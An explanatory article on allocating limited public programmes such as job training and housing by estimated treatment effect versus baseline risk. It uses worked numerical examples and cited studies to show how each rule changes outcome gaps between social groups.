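# Allocating help by estimated treatment effect to narrow outcome gaps between groups

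## Allocation rules, baseline risk and treatment effects

An allocation rule determines who receives a limited programme or service, given what the provider knows about each person. Employment offices need one when a training course has fewer seats than jobseekers who could benefit, and housing agencies need one when applicants outnumber vacant flats. Many public services now rank people by predicted risk. They use a statistical model to estimate how likely each person is to do badly without help, and put those at highest risk first. Another approach is to rank people by how much the help would improve their prospects. The two rankings can prioritise quite different people. Social groups often differ in their risks and in how much they gain from help, so the choice of ranking also affects inequality between groups.

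### Two outcomes for every person

Suppose an employment office has 1,000 newly registered jobseekers and a training programme with a capacity of 200. The office wants to prevent long-term unemployment, meaning a year or more without work. Let Y = 1 if a person becomes long-term unemployed and Y = 0 otherwise. Let X be what the office has on file about a person before it allocates places: age, schooling, past jobs and earlier benefit claims.

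Each jobseeker has two potential outcomes, Y(0) without a place on the programme and Y(1) with one. The number in brackets shows whether they have a place, while Y itself is still 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a good one. The treatment effect for that person is Y(0) − Y(1). It equals 1 if the programme would spare them a year of unemployment, 0 if it would change nothing, and −1 if it would do harm, say because the course took up weeks in which they would otherwise have found a job. Much of the literature subtracts the other way round. For example, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how public institutions use predictions, uses Y(1) − Y(0), which makes the effect negative when a programme cuts unemployment.

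"Without a place" also needs a definition, because the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause, as Holland (1986) stressed in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. A jobseeker who does not get a training place normally still sees a counsellor, so Y(0) is the outcome under ordinary service, and the effect is what training adds to it.

Nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person, which Holland named the fundamental problem of causal inference. In his example, a schoolchild spends a year on a new arithmetic course. Her teachers see her test score afterwards but can never see the score she would have had after the old course. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2020) gives the example of Zeus, a heart patient who dies after a transplant. To know that the transplant killed him, one would have to know that he would have lived without it. Similarly, when a trainee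 finds work in the fourth month, the employment office cannot tell from her file whether she found it because of the course or would have found it anyway.

Averages are easier to estimate. The office can use the trainees' outcomes to learn about the average of Y(1), and the outcomes of people without places to learn about the average of Y(0). The difference between the two averages is the average effect. The office can make this comparison separately for each kind of person in its files, which gives two quantities for every X. Baseline risk, E[Y(0) | X], is the share of people with characteristics X who would become long-term unemployed if none of them got a place. The estimated effect, E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], also called the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), is how far that share would fall if all of them got one. (E[ ] reads "the average of", and the bar reads "among people with".)

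Suppose, to keep things small, that only work history matters and that the office knows the true figures:

| Work history | People | Risk without a place | Risk with a place | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long spells out of work | 200 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Some gaps | 300 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Steady employment | 500 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Each row is a stratum, a set of people who share a value (in practice, often a band of values) of the variable the office sorts by. A stratum's average effect doesn't determine the effects on the individuals in it. The effect of 0.20 in the middle row could mean that training rescues 20% of these people and harms nobody, or that it rescues 30% and harms 10%. The recorded outcomes would be the same in both cases.

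### Three ways to hand out 200 places

With no programme at all, 390 of the 1,000 become long-term unemployed. The office could then follow any of three rules:

- The random rule draws lots, so everyone has the same chance of a place, here one in five.
- The risk-based rule gives a place to anyone for whom E[Y(0) | X] > t, where t is a cut-off that the office sets at the point where places run out.
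- The effect-based rule gives a place to anyone for whom E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t, with its own cut-off.

The risk-based rule fills the course with the 200 people who have been out of work longest and prevents 10 cases of long-term unemployment. The effect-based rule gives all the places to people with some gaps in their record and prevents 40. A lottery prevents about 16, so in this example it beats the risk-based rule.

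Those figures are invented so that the two rules choose different people. If training cut the top row's risk by 25 points instead of 5, both rules would choose the same 200 people. Liu and colleagues explain that no other rule that uses X can do better on average than choosing the people with the largest effects until capacity runs out. That holds if the only aim is to prevent as many bad outcomes as possible and the effects are known exactly, which they never are.

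The estimated effect can never exceed baseline risk, because a programme cannot prevent unemployment that was never going to happen. If help always works, Y(1) is 0 for everybody, the effect equals the baseline risk, and the two rules give the same ranking. Liu and colleagues compare this to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because the umbrella reliably keeps the rain off. Their closest real case is cash help for people in Los Angeles whom a model flags as likely to become homeless, and they say prediction is enough there only if the money is extremely effective. When help is less effective, people at low risk can still be expected to gain little, but people at high risk will not necessarily gain much.

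### Why services usually ration by risk

Unemployment insurance in the United States has worked this way since a 1993 federal law told the states to score new claimants, pick out those most likely to use up their benefits, and refer them to job-search services. Washington State uses a model built on past claims to estimate that probability from education, county, occupation, industry and a few other facts, then ranks claimants from highest to lowest, according to the Washington State Employment Security Department's *Worker profiling and reemployment services*. Most states reported using some kind of statistical system in a 2014 questionnaire, according to *Reemployment Services* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A 2018 law lets states aim the main federal programme of this type at other claimants too, as the Maryland Department of Labor notes.

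About 78% of public employment services in OECD countries (a group of mostly rich economies) use tools that sort jobseekers by their prospects, according to the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*. The Flemish service in Belgium sorts people into bands by their chance of finding work within six months. Its counsellors give top priority to those below 35% and to people whose records are too incomplete to score. The hypothetical German system in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) allocates support by risk alone, giving it to every jobseeker whose predicted risk of long-term unemployment exceeds a cut-off.

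Outside employment, many American cities have used the VI-SPDAT to prioritize homeless people for scarce housing support. This questionnaire scores a person's vulnerability through a caseworker interview of about an hour. Its developer has since announced that cities should phase it out. Courts in Cook County, Illinois, have also used predicted risk to recommend which defendants should be supervised before trial.

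Agencies allocate help by risk largely because it is convenient. A risk model needs records of who did badly, which agencies already hold, and doesn't require a trial. An agency can also check the model easily by waiting a year and comparing its predictions with what happened. It can't check an individual's predicted treatment effect this way, because it observes that person's outcome either with help or without it, never both.

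Ranking by risk also fits a widespread view that the neediest should come first. Liu and colleagues consider that a legitimate ground for the rule, but they want institutions to defend the rule openly as a moral choice rather than assume it is also the efficient one. The OECD argues that ranking by risk is efficient because it saves money on people who would have found work by themselves. That is a sound reason to leave out the people in the bottom row of the table, but it does not help to choose between the other two rows.

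The Austrian employment service planned to use the same kind of score differently. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, describe its plan to concentrate support on jobseekers with middling prospects, on the theory that expensive programmes do little for people with very good or very bad ones. The plan relies on a guess about treatment effects based on risk, the same guess built into the table above. Zezulka and Genin object that nobody had given a substantive argument for reading a risk score as an estimate of how well a programme works. For example, people with high scores may resemble those who got ineffective programmes in the past.

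Many risk models do not quite predict baseline risk either. Liu and colleagues point out that models are usually fitted to all past cases together, including people who received help. Suppose the office had trained half of the people in the middle row in earlier years. In its files, 40% of such people would have become long-term unemployed, although their baseline risk is 50%. A model fitted to those files would understate their risk by ten points and rank them below a group with a baseline risk of 45% that had never received training.

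### What it takes to estimate an effect

To rank by effect, the office has to get from recorded outcomes to potential ones. The step it wants to take is

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] = E[Y | no place, X] − E[Y | place, X].

The effect-based rule requires the quantity on the left-hand side. The right-hand side is a simple comparison of rates in the files, and it equals the left-hand side only under certain conditions.

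Consistency is the mildest of these conditions. It requires that the recorded outcome for a trainee is her Y(1), and the recorded outcome for someone without a place is his Y(0). If the files record a two-day CV workshop and a six-month course under the same code, "with a place" has no single meaning and the condition may fail.

Unconfoundedness is much harder to satisfy. It requires that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets a place is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Suppose the course has no effect, and half the people in the middle row are highly motivated and have a 40% risk of long-term unemployment, while the other half have a 60% risk. If caseworkers notice motivation but don't record it, and give places to exactly the motivated half, the course will appear to reduce the risk by 20 points. A randomised trial prevents this by assigning places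 by chance. Analysts using ordinary records have to argue that the records include everything caseworkers acted on that also affects the risk of long-term unemployment.

*Assessing the Performance of Targeted Workforce Interventions* (Tucker, 2026) evaluates an Alabama programme that uses an algorithm to select unemployment claimants for a mandatory job-help interview. Tucker matched 16,305 participants with as many non-participants of similar age, education, gender and veteran status, and found that participants went on to earn $537 more per quarter. The estimate is more credible because neither claimants nor caseworkers can influence the selection, and because the two groups' earnings had followed nearly the same path beforehand. But the algorithm picks out high-risk claimants, so participants may well differ in risk from non-participants who match them on those four characteristics. The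 $537 is also an average over all participants, and an effect-based rule requires estimates of which participants gain more.

A failure of unconfoundedness may distort a ranking by treatment effect more than a ranking by risk. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) compares two sets of estimates from the same data, one that assumed unconfoundedness and one that allowed for unobserved factors affecting who got treated. The same people were worst off under both sets of estimates, but the people who stood to gain most differed, and the resulting rules treated 25.8% of individuals differently. This is only one dataset, but the pattern fits the general view that effects are harder to estimate than risk.

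The files must also contain some treated and some untreated people of every kind, a condition that statisticians call overlap or positivity. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) explains in general terms that this condition fails when people's characteristics almost entirely determine whether they get treated. A strictly applied risk-based rule makes it fail, because everyone above the cut-off gets a place and nobody below it does, which leaves no untreated high-risk people to compare with the treated ones. The longer a service strictly follows its risk score, the less useful its own records become for working out whom it helps.

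Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* for services that run waiting lists in priority tiers, as homelessness and housing programmes often do. A plain lottery for places is usually unacceptable because it would pass over high-need applicants. Waiting lists produce some accidental variation in who gets help, since an applicant who arrives when many flats are free may get one while a similar applicant in a crowded month does not. Comparing the two is fair only if the timing of an application is unrelated to how the applicant would fare. This condition fails if, for example, a recession leads more people to apply and also worsens their prospects. Lee and colleagues therefore propose to randomise the tier. High-risk applicants get a better chance of the top tier without being certain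 of it, and the service then works through the tiers as usual. However, the resulting estimate covers only people whose treatment depended on which tier they drew.

Finally, giving one person a place must not change another person's outcome. Hernán and Robins call violations of this condition interference, and note that they are common in educational programmes. Training could work partly by moving its graduates ahead of other applicants for the same vacancies. If so, effects measured while the programme is small would shrink as it grew. Zezulka and Genin have to assume that effects stay stable when the allocation rule or the number of places changes, and name this kind of displacement as a way the assumption could fail.

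### The outcome gap

Let G = 1 mark the group that does worse and G = 0 the other group. The outcome gap is the difference in their rates of the bad outcome:

P(Y = 1 | G = 1) − P(Y = 1 | G = 0).

Everyone in each group counts towards these rates, whether or not they got a place. Suppose the 1,000 jobseekers are half women and half men, and that women make up 120 of the 200 people with long spells out of work, 180 of the 300 with some gaps, and 200 of the 500 with steady records. Without the programme, 42.8% of the women and 35.2% of the men become long-term unemployed, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. The gap depends on which groups are compared. In the 2003 Swiss records that Zezulka and Genin used for their simulation, long-term unemployment was 3.9 points higher among women than among men, and 15.8 points higher among non-citizens than among citizens.

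Many technical definitions of fairness concern gaps in predictions rather than gaps in outcomes. A developer can constrain a model to class equal shares of women and men as high-risk, but this alone doesn't change anyone's employment. If women's true risk is higher, the constraint also moves some women down a queue that puts the highest risk first. Zezulka and Genin argue on these grounds that evaluators should assess the distribution of outcomes after a service starts using the model.

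Giving each group an equal share of places does not guarantee a smaller gap either. Suppose the office reserves 100 places for women and 100 for men, and fills them all with people who have some gaps in their record. Training prevents 20 cases in each group. The women's rate falls to 38.8% and the men's to 31.2%, so the gap is still 7.6 points.

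## How an allocation rule changes the gap between groups

In the jobseeker example, reserving equal numbers of places for women and men left the gap unchanged because the two groups gained equally. Under any allocation rule, the change in the gap depends on how much each group gains.

Let T = 1 for a person who gets a place and T = 0 for everyone else. Given consistency, and provided one person's place does not affect another's outcome, each person's recorded outcome is

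Y = Y(0) − T × [Y(0) − Y(1)].

Averaging over a group g gives the group's rate without treatment minus a quantity that we can call its gain:

gain(g) = P(T = 1 | G = g) × E[Y(0) − Y(1) | T = 1, G = g].

The first factor is the share of the group that gets a place. The second is the mean effect among those members who get one. Subtracting the other group's rate from the rate of the group behind (the one that does worse, G = 1) gives the identity

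gap under the rule = gap without treatment − [gain(1) − gain(0)].

A rule therefore narrows the gap when the group behind gains more than the other group, and widens it when the group behind gains less. If the group behind gains more and its extra gain exceeds the original gap, it moves ahead. The identity is arithmetic on potential outcomes, so it holds without randomisation or unconfoundedness. Estimating the gains from records, however, generally requires randomisation or an assumption such as unconfoundedness.

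The simplest case is a programme that takes everyone. Both shares are then 100%, and the gap shrinks by the difference between the two groups' average effects. *Measuring Changes in Disparity Gaps* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses this to study Medicare, the public health insurance that most Americans qualify for at 65, by comparing survey respondents on either side of that age. At 65, the share who had been unable to see a doctor because of the cost fell by 7.0 points among Hispanic respondents and by 3.0 points among non-Hispanic white ones, so the 17.9-point gap between them shrank by 4.0 points, or 22% (the paper gives 25%).

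### Sixty places for two hundred people

When places are scarce, the choice of rule matters too. Take two groups of 100 people. Without help, 50 people in the group behind and 40 in the other group have the bad outcome, and a programme has 60 places. The estimated effects, in percentage points, are correct and fall into three strata:

| Effect | People in the group behind | People in the other group |
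|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 40 | 20 |
| 8 points | 40 | 40 |
| 0 points | 20 | 40 |

The effect-based rule fills all 60 places from the top row, with 40 people from the group behind and 20 from the other group. The rate in the group behind falls by 40% × 20 = 8 points to 42%, and the rate in the other group falls by 20% × 20 = 4 points to 36%. The gap falls from 10 points to 6.

A lottery gives everyone a 30% chance of getting help. The average effect of help is 11.2 points in the group that is behind and 7.2 points in the other, so the lottery raises the groups' average outcomes by 3.36 and 2.16 points. This narrows the gap by 1.2 points, to 8.8.

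Now suppose that a risk-based rule also picks 40 people from the group behind and 20 from the other, but the mean effect among those picked is 9 points in each group. The groups gain 3.6 and 1.8 points on average, and the gap is 8.2 points. The mean effect among those picked is close to the average of 9.2 over all 200 people, as one would expect if risk had little to do with effect. Liu and colleagues cite a 2003 study of American unemployment claimants, which found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the programme helped.

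| Rule | Places (group behind, other) | Rate in the group behind | Rate in the other group | Gap | Bad outcomes averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0, 0 | 50% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| Lottery | 30, 30 on average | 46.6% | 37.8% | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| Risk-based | 40, 20 | 46.4% | 38.2% | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| Effect-based | 40, 20 | 42% | 36% | 6 | 12 |

The risk-based and effect-based rules give each group the same number of places, so an auditor who only counted places by group could not tell them apart. The risk-based rule averts slightly fewer bad outcomes than the lottery, and it narrows the gap a little more only because it gives the group that is behind twice as many places.

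If the two columns of effects are swapped and the baseline rates stay the same, the effect-based rule gives 20 places to the group behind and 40 to the other group. It still averts 12 bad outcomes, but the group behind gains 4 points while the other group gains 8, so their rates fall to 46% and 32% and the gap widens to 14 points. If the risk-based rule still treats 40 people in the group behind and 20 in the other, with a mean effect of 9 points, it still leaves a gap of 8.2 points, but both groups do worse than under the effect-based rule. The rate is 46.4% instead of 46% in the group behind and 38.2% instead of 32% in the other group.

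*Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) gives an extreme version of the swapped case, using a simulated tutoring system that decides how much help each student gets. A controller that knew the simulator's equations and maximised average knowledge left one group 0.51 behind on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers doubled the strength of the group difference, the controller stopped helping that group altogether, because its students learned less from each unit of help. The result comes from one simulator that the researchers built, so it shows that the pattern can happen but not how often.

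### Over-representation where effects are large

The swap reverses the result because it changes which group has more people in the top row. To state the condition in general, suppose that people in the same stratum gain equally whatever their group, and that the rule treats the same share of both groups within each stratum. The gap then shrinks by the sum, over all strata, of

share treated × effect × (share of the group behind in the stratum − share of the other group in it).

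Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, derive this expression for scarce housing in Los Angeles. They code the good outcome as 1, so their signs are converted here. The rule narrows the gap if the sum is positive, which requires the group with worse outcomes to be over-represented, on balance, in strata where effects are large and places are available.

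In the worked example, only helping people in the top row narrows the gap, by 100% × 20 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 4 points if all of them get places. Helping people in the middle row doesn't change the gap, however many get places, because the two groups have equal shares there. Helping people in the bottom row doesn't change it because help has no effect on them. So 6 points is the smallest gap that any rule treating the two groups alike within each row can reach, even with 200 places, and the effect-based rule reaches it with 60.

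Jo and colleagues use a similar calculation to show why large gaps are hard to close. Their example has two strata and a baseline gap of 20 percentage points. Even if everyone in the stratum where the worse-off group is over-represented gets housing, the full 20-point reduction has to come from that stratum. If the groups' shares in it differ by 40 points, housing must lower the rate of the bad outcome there by 50 points.

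If a larger share of the group behind has effects above every possible cut-off, and help harms nobody, an effect-based rule narrows the gap at any capacity. Otherwise, whether the gap narrows or widens can depend on capacity. Suppose each group has 100 people and the average gap between them is 10 points. In the group behind, help would raise 10 people's outcomes by 20 points, 80 people's by 8 points and 10 people's by nothing. In the other group, the corresponding numbers of people are 20, 20 and 60. With 30 places, the effect-based rule treats 10 people in the group behind and 20 in the other, which widens the gap to 12 points. With 130 places, it also treats everyone with an effect of 8 points, which narrows the gap to 7.2. A 30-place pilot would therefore show the gap widening, even though a 130-place programme would narrow it.

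Jo and colleagues prove that for any rule based on risk strata alone, some rule based on both risk and effect strata leaves a gap no larger. This result is weaker than it may sound, because the second rule can ignore the effect strata. The theorem does not imply that treating the largest effects first is the rule that narrows the gap, and in the swapped example it isn't.

A group-aware rule can narrow the gap further. In the original example, the programme could give all 60 places to the worse-off group, starting with the people who have the largest effects. That group's rate would fall by 9.6 points to 40.4%, close to the other group's 40%, and 65 places would close the gap. But the other group's rate would be 40% instead of the 36% it has under the effect-based rule, and the 60 places would prevent 9.6 bad outcomes instead of 12. Jo and colleagues show that a group-aware rule can reach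 equal outcomes if each group's average effect is at least as large as its distance from the best-off group. They also note that many sensitive services are not allowed to use protected characteristics.

### Who gets places within each group

The difference in gains can come from three sources, which Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, separate for any treatment and any pair of groups. They count higher outcomes as better. With the sign converted, the gain of the group behind minus the gain of the other group is the sum of

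- a prevalence part: the average effect in the group behind × the difference in the shares treated;
- an effect part: the share treated in the other group × the difference in average effects;
- a selection part: the covariance between treatment and effect in the group behind, minus the same covariance in the other group.

The covariance measures how much more a group gains than it would if the same number of places went to randomly chosen members. It is positive when the places go to members who benefit more than the group's average.

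In the example, the risk-based and effect-based rules have the same prevalence part, 2.24 points, and the same effect part, 0.80. They differ only in the selection part, which adds 0.96 points under the effect-based rule and subtracts 1.24 under the risk-based rule. The people the risk-based rule selects from the lagging group have a mean effect of 9 points, while a random draw from that group would average 11.2. In the other group, the people it selects have a higher mean effect than a random draw, which would average 7.2.

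Older regression methods for explaining gaps assume that a treatment has the same effect on everyone in a group, so they leave out the selection part. Yu and Elwert studied how college graduation contributes to the income gap between children of richer and poorer parents, and found that selection played a part that earlier work had missed. The split between the prevalence and effect parts is partly a convention. Weighting the difference in shares by the other group's average effect changes the prevalence part to 1.44 and the effect part to 1.60, with the same total.

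Many audits look for equal treatment rates, but these remove only the prevalence part of the gap. A committee of the Los Angeles homelessness authority reported in 2018 that the city's system matched Black and white clients to housing at equal rates, but that Black clients returned to homelessness more often than any other group. Those figures alone can't show whether the cause was higher baseline risk, smaller effects of the housing, or poorer selection. Jo and colleagues also give a condition under which equal treatment rates produce equal outcomes. The condition uses each group's average effect, which is correct if places within the group are assigned at random. Otherwise, it must also include the selection part. For a lottery in the worked example, the condition would require treating 250% of each group.

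The share in the identity counts people who take part, but an agency often controls only the offer. Caseworkers in Los Angeles described recommending Black clients for housing that no landlord would rent to them. If 20 of the 40 people offered places in the group behind declined, and the places stayed empty, that group's gain would fall from 8 points to 4. The gap would then stay at 10 even though the effect-based rule had ranked everybody correctly. *Mind the Gap* (2023) shows that this problem can arise even when effects have the same distribution in both groups. If an agency ranks people by how much an offer would help them, its ranking combines the programme's effect with their chance of accepting. Characteristics that influence only acceptance can then produce a gap. The paper recommends auditing take-up and effectiveness separately because they need different remedies.

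### When help works equally well for everyone

Suppose the effect is 10 points for all 200 people. Sixty places then avert 6 bad outcomes whoever gets them. A lottery lowers each group's rate by 3 points on average. Giving 40 places to the group behind and 20 to the other group lowers their rates by 4 and 2 points instead. This narrows the gap from 10 points to 8, but compared with the lottery, the other group loses the 1 point that the group behind gains. With a constant effect and a fixed number of places, no reallocation can improve one group's rate without worsening the other's.

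Unequal effects remove this constraint. In the worked example, the effect-based rule gives the other group 20 places instead of the lottery's 30, yet the group's rate is 36%, compared with 37.8% under the lottery. The 20 people treated under the effect-based rule each gain 20 points, while many of the 30 treated under the lottery gain little or nothing. A group does better than under a lottery when the share of the group treated, times the mean effect among those treated, exceeds the lottery's share times the group's average effect. But a group can also do worse. If 60 people in the group behind had effects of 20 points and nobody in the other group did, the other group would get no places and would lose any benefit a lottery would have brought it.

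In *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, Zezulka and Genin (2023) built a toy model of a public employment service. Half of the jobseekers are women. Sixty per cent of women and 20% of the others have care obligations, which raise the risk of long-term unemployment by 30 percentage points. A fifth of each group has high educational attainment, which lowers the risk by 20 points, and a place on a programme lowers it by 20 points for everyone. At first, the service gives places at random to 40% of jobseekers, and 56% of women and 44% of the others become long-term unemployed. The service then fits a risk score to these records, with gender among the inputs, and uses the score in one of two ways.

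One rule, modelled on Flemish practice, gives priority to the people at highest risk. It treats everyone with care obligations and nobody else, so 60% of women and 20% of the others are treated. The gap without any programme is also 12 points, so the identity gives a new gap of 12 − (60% − 20%) × 20 = 4 points. Women's rate falls to 52%, the others' rises to 48%, and the overall rate stays at 50%.

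The other rule resembles the Austrian plan to concentrate on people with middling prospects, and gives everyone in a middle band of risk a two-thirds chance of a place. Because the score uses gender, women with care obligations and low education fall above the band and get no places, while other jobseekers with the same care obligations and education fall inside it. The rule treats about 29% of women and 56% of the others. Unemployment becomes 58% among women and 41% among the others, so the gap widens to 17 points. Overall unemployment falls slightly, to 49%, but only because the rule treats about 43% of jobseekers instead of the 40% that the budget allows. Scaling the places back to 40% returns the overall rate to 50% and leaves the gap at 17 points.

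Both rules use the same score, so a fairness test of the score alone would not distinguish them. The model is not a good test of the Austrian plan because it gives everyone the same gain, while the plan assumes unequal gains. Zezulka and Genin list unequal gains as an extension, and their later work on Swiss records allows for them.

### Levelling down

The high-risk-first rule in the toy model cuts the gap by two-thirds but raises long-term unemployment among people who are not women from 44% to 48%. Hounzinhin and colleagues would call this levelling down, which they define as narrowing a gap while lowering the mean outcome of at least one group. With no programme, 52% of people who are not women would become long-term unemployed, so the rule harms them only relative to the lottery it replaces.

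*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses a narrower definition, under which the better-off group's loss benefits nobody else. The toy model does not meet it, because the places that the better-off group loses go to women. A service would clearly meet it if, in the swapped example, it ran the effect-based rule but left the other group's 40 places empty. The gap would fall from 14 points to 6, but only because the other group's rate would rise from 32% to 40% while the group behind stayed at 46%.

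Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that methods for making algorithms fair often harm some people without helping anyone, because they measure only the difference between groups. For example, a constraint that equalises error rates in cancer screening can be met by missing more cancers in the group that the model served well. They object that this harm is needless and can rarely be justified in the settings where such models are used. Something similar has happened in practice with the system that Meta adopted to comply with a legal settlement on discrimination in ad delivery. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), the system reduced the differences that the settlement measures but made ads more expensive for advertisers, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

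One remedy, proposed by Mittelstadt and colleagues, is to set minimum acceptable rates for every group instead of requiring equal rates. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping the goal of equality but tying it to a baseline for each group, so that nobody can achieve equality by making the better-off group worse off. It traces the objection to levelling down to the philosophers Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp.

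Whether a service can narrow a gap while respecting such floors depends on its budget. Hounzinhin and colleagues consider a single step in which help has the same positive effect in both groups. They prove that if the total amount of help stays the same or shrinks, and neither group's predicted knowledge may fall below its level under the current plan, the predicted gap cannot change. With more help, the gap can narrow as long as someone in the group behind can still receive more. In the constant-effect example, 12 extra places for the group behind would narrow the gap from 10 points to 8.8 without making the other group worse off.

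This result doesn't carry over to programmes with unequal effects, where a service may be wasting some of its places. In the worked example, the risk-based rule gives the two groups rates of 46.4% and 38.2%. If floors protect those rates, the service can still switch to the effect-based rule with the same 60 places, improve both rates and narrow the gap from 8.2 points to 6. After the switch, any further gain for one group must come from the other group or from extra places, because the effect-based rule already averts as many bad outcomes as 60 places can.

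Hounzinhin and colleagues also tested floors over 25 rounds of simulated tutoring. A controller that targeted the knowledge gap and kept both groups above their floors narrowed the gap by 0.10 to 0.18 on the 0 to 1 scale, using 9 to 14% more help than the original plan. A controller without floors or extra help narrowed the gap about as much but lowered the better-off group's knowledge by 0.05 to 0.09. Simply giving the extra help to the group that was behind worked as well as the controller with floors when the difference between the groups was weak or moderate, and better when it was strong.

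## When treatment effects do not depend on group within a stratum

The formula for how far a rule narrows the gap, when it treats both groups alike within each stratum, rests on an assumption: people in the same stratum gain equally on average, whatever their group. Let S be the variable that the service sorts people by. The assumption is that, for every value s that occurs in both groups,

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | S = s, G = 1] = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | S = s, G = 0].

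Both sides then equal E[Y(0) − Y(1) | S = s], the average effect for the whole stratum, so a planner needs only one effect per stratum to work out how a rule will change the gap. Whether the condition holds depends on what S is.

In the worked example with 60 places, the risk-based rule picks 40 people from the group behind and 20 from the other group. These 60 people form the high-risk stratum, and everyone else forms the low-risk stratum. The table shows one way to divide the 200 people that agrees with all the earlier figures. In this division, baseline risk for both groups is 80% in the high-risk stratum and 30% in the low-risk stratum.

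| Stratum | Group | People | With an effect of 20 | With 8 | With 0 | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Behind | 40 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| High risk | Other | 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Low risk | Behind | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 12.7 |
| Low risk | Other | 80 | 15 | 30 | 35 | 6.75 |

Treatment effects do not depend on group at high risk, but they do at low risk. Suppose a planner ignores group and estimates one effect per risk stratum, 9 points at high risk and 9.3 at low risk. For a programme that takes all 200 people, the formula gives 9 × (0.40 − 0.20) + 9.3 × (0.60 − 0.80), which is about zero, so the planner expects the gap to stay at 10 points. It actually falls to 6, because the single low-risk estimate is 3.4 points too low for the group behind and 2.5 points too high for the other group.

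### Equal averages and equal distributions

The condition requires only that the average effect in a stratum be the same in both groups, which is weaker than requiring the same distribution of effects. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) proves that, with a yes-or-no outcome, the average effect is the share of people helped minus the share harmed, because the effect on each person is 1, 0 or −1. Two groups can therefore have the same average effect even if help harms nobody in one and some people in the other. The gap changes by the same amount either way, but only people in the second group risk being harmed.

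Outcome data put only loose limits on the shares of people helped and harmed. Plecko and Bareinboim derive these limits for survival, so the signs are converted here to apply to risks. In the first section's table, the middle row of jobseekers had a 50% risk without a place and a 30% risk with one. Given those rates, the harmed share could be anywhere from 0 to 30%, and the helped share would be 20 points higher. But if help harms nobody, the average effect equals the share helped, so equal averages imply equal distributions.

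*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that subgroup averages keep the differences between subgroups but hide the variation within each. Finer subgroups keep more of that variation but make the averages harder to estimate.

### Sorting by principal stratum

A principal stratum is the set of people who share the same pair of outcomes with and without treatment, so treatment effects within it cannot differ between groups. A yes-or-no outcome gives four strata, which Plecko and Bareinboim call helped, harmed, safe and doomed. Among jobseekers, the helped avoid long-term unemployment only if they get a place, and the harmed avoid it only if they don't. The safe avoid it either way and the doomed never do. The treatment effects in the four strata are 1, −1, 0 and 0 respectively.

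Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, use the same four strata for a judge who decides whether to detain an arrestee, where the bad outcome is a new crime before the case ends. They stress that the decision can change the observed outcome but not the person's stratum, which is fixed beforehand. They use the strata to define a fairness criterion called principal fairness.

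No service can sort people this way, because it never observes the same person's outcome both with and without training. A trainee who finds work may be helped or safe, and an untrained jobseeker who stays out of work may be helped or doomed. Under monotonicity, the assumption that training harms nobody, a trainee who still becomes long-term unemployed must be doomed, and an untrained person who finds work must be safe. But even once outcomes are known, the service cannot identify any member of the helped stratum, the people the allocation is meant to reach.

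Imai and Jiang show that if help harms nobody (monotonicity) and unconfoundedness holds, an analyst can estimate the share of each group in each stratum from two rates: the group's rate of the bad outcome if nobody were treated, and its rate if everybody were. In the worked example these are 50% and 38.8% for the group behind, so 50% of its members are safe, 11.2% are helped and 38.8% are doomed. For the other group the shares are 60%, 7.2% and 32.8%. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025) also relies on unconfoundedness to estimate such shares separately by protected attribute, in a study of teachers' advice on school tracks. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that without monotonicity, no amount of observational or experimental data can determine the joint distribution of outcomes with and without treatment. They also doubt that monotonicity holds in cases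 such as surgery, because surgery can kill.

### Sorting by estimated effect

A service can observe recorded characteristics, so the next candidate is an estimated effect that uses group membership as an input. Write τ(X, G) for E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X, G], and sort people by its value. Then

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | τ = s, G = g]
= E[ E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X, G] | τ = s, G = g ]
= E[ τ(X, G) | τ = s, G = g ]
= s.

The first step uses the law of iterated expectations to replace the average over a set of people with the average of the averages for each kind of person in the set. The inner average is τ by definition, and everyone in the set has τ = s, so the result is s for both groups and the condition holds. It holds even where the two groups reach s with quite different characteristics, such as women with some gaps in their record and men with none.

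The derivation uses the true average effect for each kind of person, but a service has only an estimate. The condition then requires the errors to have the same average in both groups at each value of the estimate. Including group among the inputs does not ensure this. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, simulated a randomised experiment with groups of 150 and 100 people and fitted several standard machine-learning methods with group as an input. The average predicted effect in each group still differed from the true average, and the error differed between the groups. These methods minimise error over the whole sample and pull uncertain estimates towards the overall mean, so errors that cancel across the sample need not cancel within a group.

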